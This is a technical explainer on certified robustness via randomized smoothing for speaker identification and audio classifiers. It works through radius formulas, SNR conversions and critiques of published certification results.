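A list of certified accuracies may also combine results from several systems. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, choosing the best σ for each radius. The system that reaches 49% has a clean accuracy of 67%, while the one that reaches 12% has a clean accuracy of 44%. An operator can't deploy all of these systems at once, and so should look at the curve for one σ.

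### Embeddings and enrolled voices

Korzh and colleagues adapted smoothing to systems that compare a recording's embedding with enrolled voices. Instead of counting names, their method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies into a smoothed embedding $g(x)$. If $c_1$ is the nearest enrolled reference and $c_2$ the second nearest, they compute

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1 - c_2\|_2}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi).$$

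The angle brackets denote a dot product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length one. The score φ lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when the smoothed embedding is equally far from both references, so it takes the place of $p_A$.

They tested ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote, a network that takes the waveform directly. The test enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and used three-second clips from 118 of the VoxCeleb2 speakers. Without smoothing, accuracy was 95.0% for ECAPA-TDNN and 88.3% for Pyannote. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 raised the equal error rate (EER) from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. With up to 100,000 noisy copies, computation took about 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN and 30 for Pyannote, presumably per recording. That is slow but feasible, whereas *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*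 (2021) judged tens of thousands of passes per sentence infeasible for a large speech recogniser.

Korzh and colleagues publish the certified accuracies as curves rather than in a table. At σ = 0.01, the radius axes run only to about 0.003 or 0.004 for Pyannote, depending on the plot, and to about 0.004 for ECAPA-TDNN, or 0.006 in the plot that includes longer clips. In the plots that include σ = 0.05, they run to about 0.010 and 0.015. More noise made larger radii certifiable but lowered accuracy. Enrolling more speakers also lowered certified accuracy, while longer clips and more enrolment recordings raised it up to a point.

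The formula helps explain why these radii are so small. Suppose the smoothed embedding has a dot product of 0.7 with the right speaker's reference and 0.3 with the nearest other speaker's, and the two references have a dot product of 0.3 with each other. Then φ is 0.67 and the radius is 0.0044. If the right speaker's reference were the nearest for all 100,000 noisy copies, an ordinary vote would give the same recording a radius of 0.038.

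Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary smoothing gave larger radii, but suggest that their method suits systems without class probabilities. Ordinary smoothing also works on those systems, because its vote needs only a name for each noisy copy. The nearest enrolled voice supplies that name, even for a customer who enrolled yesterday. Korzh and colleagues also say that their method can't certify verification, because it needs two references. Ordinary smoothing could, by treating "accept" and "reject" at a fixed threshold as the two possible answers.

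The printed theorem can overstate the radius because the second-nearest reference isn't always the one that limits it. Suppose the dot products are 0.70 with the right speaker's reference, 0.40 with rival B's and 0.38 with rival C's, and that the right speaker's reference has a dot product of 0.8 with B's and 0.1 with C's. B is the nearer rival and gives a radius of 0.0063, but C gives 0.0030. Computing the radius for every rival and keeping the smallest would fix this.

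Korzh and colleagues' method computes a confidence interval for the distance to each of $K$ enrolled voices, and they give the probability of error as $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$. With their default $\alpha$ of 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, that is 67%. The real risk is probably far lower because the intervals are cautious, but "99.9% confidence" would still be wrong. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million would reduce the figure to 0.1% and probably change the results little, since varying $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.0001 hardly affected their curves.

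### What the radius means in decibels

An L2 radius is hard to compare with the usual budget, which limits the change to each sample. Joshi and colleagues, who used smoothing as an empirical defence, describe it as certifiable only for the L2 norm. But an L2 guarantee implies a weaker L-infinity guarantee, because if no sample in a clip of $d$ samples changes by more than $R/\sqrt{d}$, the L2 norm of the change is at most $R$. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for converting between norms.

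A three-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has $d$ = 48,000, so the divisor $\sqrt{d}$ is 219. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.06, its L2 norm is 13.1. The lowest SNR within the radius $R$ is then $20\log_{10}(13.1/R)$ dB.

| L2 radius | Lowest SNR | L-infinity guarantee | 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (near the end of most ECAPA-TDNN axes, σ = 0.01) | 70.3 dB | 0.000018 | 0.6 |
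| 0.015 (near the end of the axis for σ up to 0.05) | 58.9 dB | 0.000068 | 2.2 |
| 0.038 (ceiling for a vote with σ = 0.01 and 100,000 copies) | 50.8 dB | 0.00017 | 5.7 |
| 0.438 (needed for the usual budget) | 29.5 dB | 0.002 | 65.5 |

In the first row, the L-infinity guarantee is smaller than one integer step, so if the attacker has to save a 16-bit file, it covers only the original recording. The L2 guarantee covers more, such as a change of one step in any 17,000 of the 48,000 samples.

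The usual budget of 0.002 needs a radius of 0.438, about 110 times larger than 0.004. A better network alone can't reach that radius, because even if it identified the speaker correctly in all 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 0.115, which is noise with almost twice the amplitude of the speech. The network would have to recognise voices almost perfectly at an SNR of about −6 dB.

For a given L2 radius, quadrupling the length of a clip halves the L-infinity guarantee. A longer clip also contains more of the voice, so the system may tolerate more noise, but the noise level σ would have to double to keep the same guarantee. Korzh and colleagues consider an L-infinity guarantee that doesn't depend on length unachievable.

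The gap doesn't show that attacks of 0.002 succeed. Korzh and colleagues also attacked the Pyannote system with PGD, plotting results for L2 norms up to 1.0, and found it much more robust than the certificates could prove. They caution that a stronger attack might narrow the difference between measured and certified robustness. Nobody knows whether an attack could succeed with a budget between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack found so far.

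### Guarantees on features and on processed audio

Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues computed certificates for speaker identification in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), before Korzh and colleagues, who describe their own work as the first. The 2019 paper used 1,172 LibriSpeech speakers and added the noise to features computed from the speech, not to the waveform. One smoothed network classified the speaker's gender, and another then chose among speakers of that gender. For women, with σ = 0.025, this two-step method raised the average radius from 0.123 to 0.255, while certified accuracy stayed at about 89%.

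These radii are in feature units, so they can't go in the table above. They are also too large for the sampling method, since certifying a radius of 0.255, more than ten times σ, by counting votes would take over $10^{24}$ noisy copies. Chandrasekaran and colleagues rescaled the original network's outputs after removing speakers of the other gender, which may explain the large values. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that proven robustness improved.

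In June 2026, *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* examined how easily such guarantees get mixed up, using spoken keywords and environmental sounds. For the environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, the system certified 68.4% of clips when noise was added to the log-Mel spectrogram and 65.5% when it was added to the waveform, counting any correct answer with a radius above zero. The higher figure covers changes to the spectrogram, not the waveform. Because of the logarithm, a small change to the waveform can cause a large change in a quiet part of the spectrogram, so no fixed factor converts one radius to the other.

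Processing the audio after adding noise also changes which system the proof covers. If software adds noise to the waveform and then clips every sample to between −1 and 1, the proof still covers all waveform changes within the radius, but it applies to the network with clipping. The guarantee therefore holds for the deployed system only if that system clips too. In the keyword test, clipping lowered the certified share from 92.3% to 80.1%, and in the environmental test from 68.7% to 53.7%.

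The size of that effect probably depends on loudness. The published SNRs imply that the software scaled every clip to an RMS amplitude of 1, so clipping at ±1 cut off much of the sound. In the keyword test, the total change was about 272 times the noise. Ordinary speech with peaks below 1 would lose much less to clipping at the same σ of 0.0025.

The study's median radii reach the ceiling set by sampling. Both datasets have a median of 0.007996 at σ = 0.0025, the largest radius that 10,000 copies allow. At least half of the clips in each dataset had a unanimous vote, so the medians don't show which system is more robust. The corresponding SNRs are 84.0 dB for the one-second keyword clips and 91.0 dB for the five-second environmental sounds, and the difference comes entirely from clip length.

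The study recommends reporting:

- the certified object, meaning which system and which representation the proof is about;
- where the perturbation enters, for example the waveform or the spectrogram;
- the gain policy, or how the software sets the loudness;
- the raw radius;
- the radius relative to the signal, as an SNR;
- any processing after the noise.

A report on speaker identification should also give the clip length, σ, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a curve ends because the network fails or because too few copies were sampled to certify a larger radius.

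### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance from the input within which the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with a fixed probability of 75%, and so certifies every input. An altered recording that the system already mistakes for a bank's customer can also have a certificate, which then means that further changes within the certified distance won't correct the mistake.

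They also warn that attackers may use the radii to guide their search, so only trusted users should see them. And they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other precautions. Korzh and colleagues note that their certificate for one recording doesn't cover a new recording by the same person and doesn't protect against deepfakes.

Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is still protection, but answer that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. A stronger reply is that certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the classifier that always gives the same name would score very badly on a test with many speakers. The certificate for an incoming recording can also be informative. Suppose attackers can change a recording by an L2 norm of at most 0.02, and the incoming recording has a certified radius of 0.03. The original must then lie within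 that radius, so the system would have given it the same name, and the perturbation didn't cause any error in the answer.

A certificate for an altered recording covers the original only if there is a trustworthy limit on the size of the attacker's change and that limit is smaller than the certified radius. At present it rarely is. An attack at the usual budget can have an L2 norm of 0.44, so a certified radius of 0.004 around the altered recording guarantees nothing about the original. Cullen and colleagues are right about today's speaker systems mainly because the radii are so small. If the radii were a hundred times larger, most of their objection to the certificates themselves would no longer hold, though deepfakes would remain a problem.

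### Proofs and attacks on one plot

An evaluator can plot certified and adversarial accuracy together as lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy if both use the same system, recordings, norm, loudness and clip length. The attack must target the smoothed system with the same σ and averaging, and both curves must count abstentions the same way.

A certified curve for one system can still be compared with an attack-based curve for another. Cohen and colleagues plotted an attack-based curve for an ordinary network beside certified curves for smoothed ones. The certified curve is a lower bound on the smoothed system's accuracy under attack, and the attack-based curve is an upper bound on the ordinary network's. Where the certified curve is higher, the smoothed system is therefore more robust on those test images, apart from a small risk of sampling error. Where it is lower, the curves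 don't show which system is more robust. The gap between the curves isn't a range for either system's accuracy, because each curve bounds a different system.

Comparing a certificate with an attack in a different norm requires a conversion first. Suppose that a smoothed system has 85% clean accuracy on three-second clips and 60% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.004, and that L-infinity PGD with ε = 0.002 reduces its accuracy to 40%. On an L-infinity axis, the certified result is at 0.000018 and the attack result is at 0.002. Robust accuracy is between 60% and 85% at the smaller budget and between 0% and 40% at the larger one. Showing both points on one plot is only practical with a logarithmic axis, because a linear axis would squeeze the whole certified curve against the left edge.
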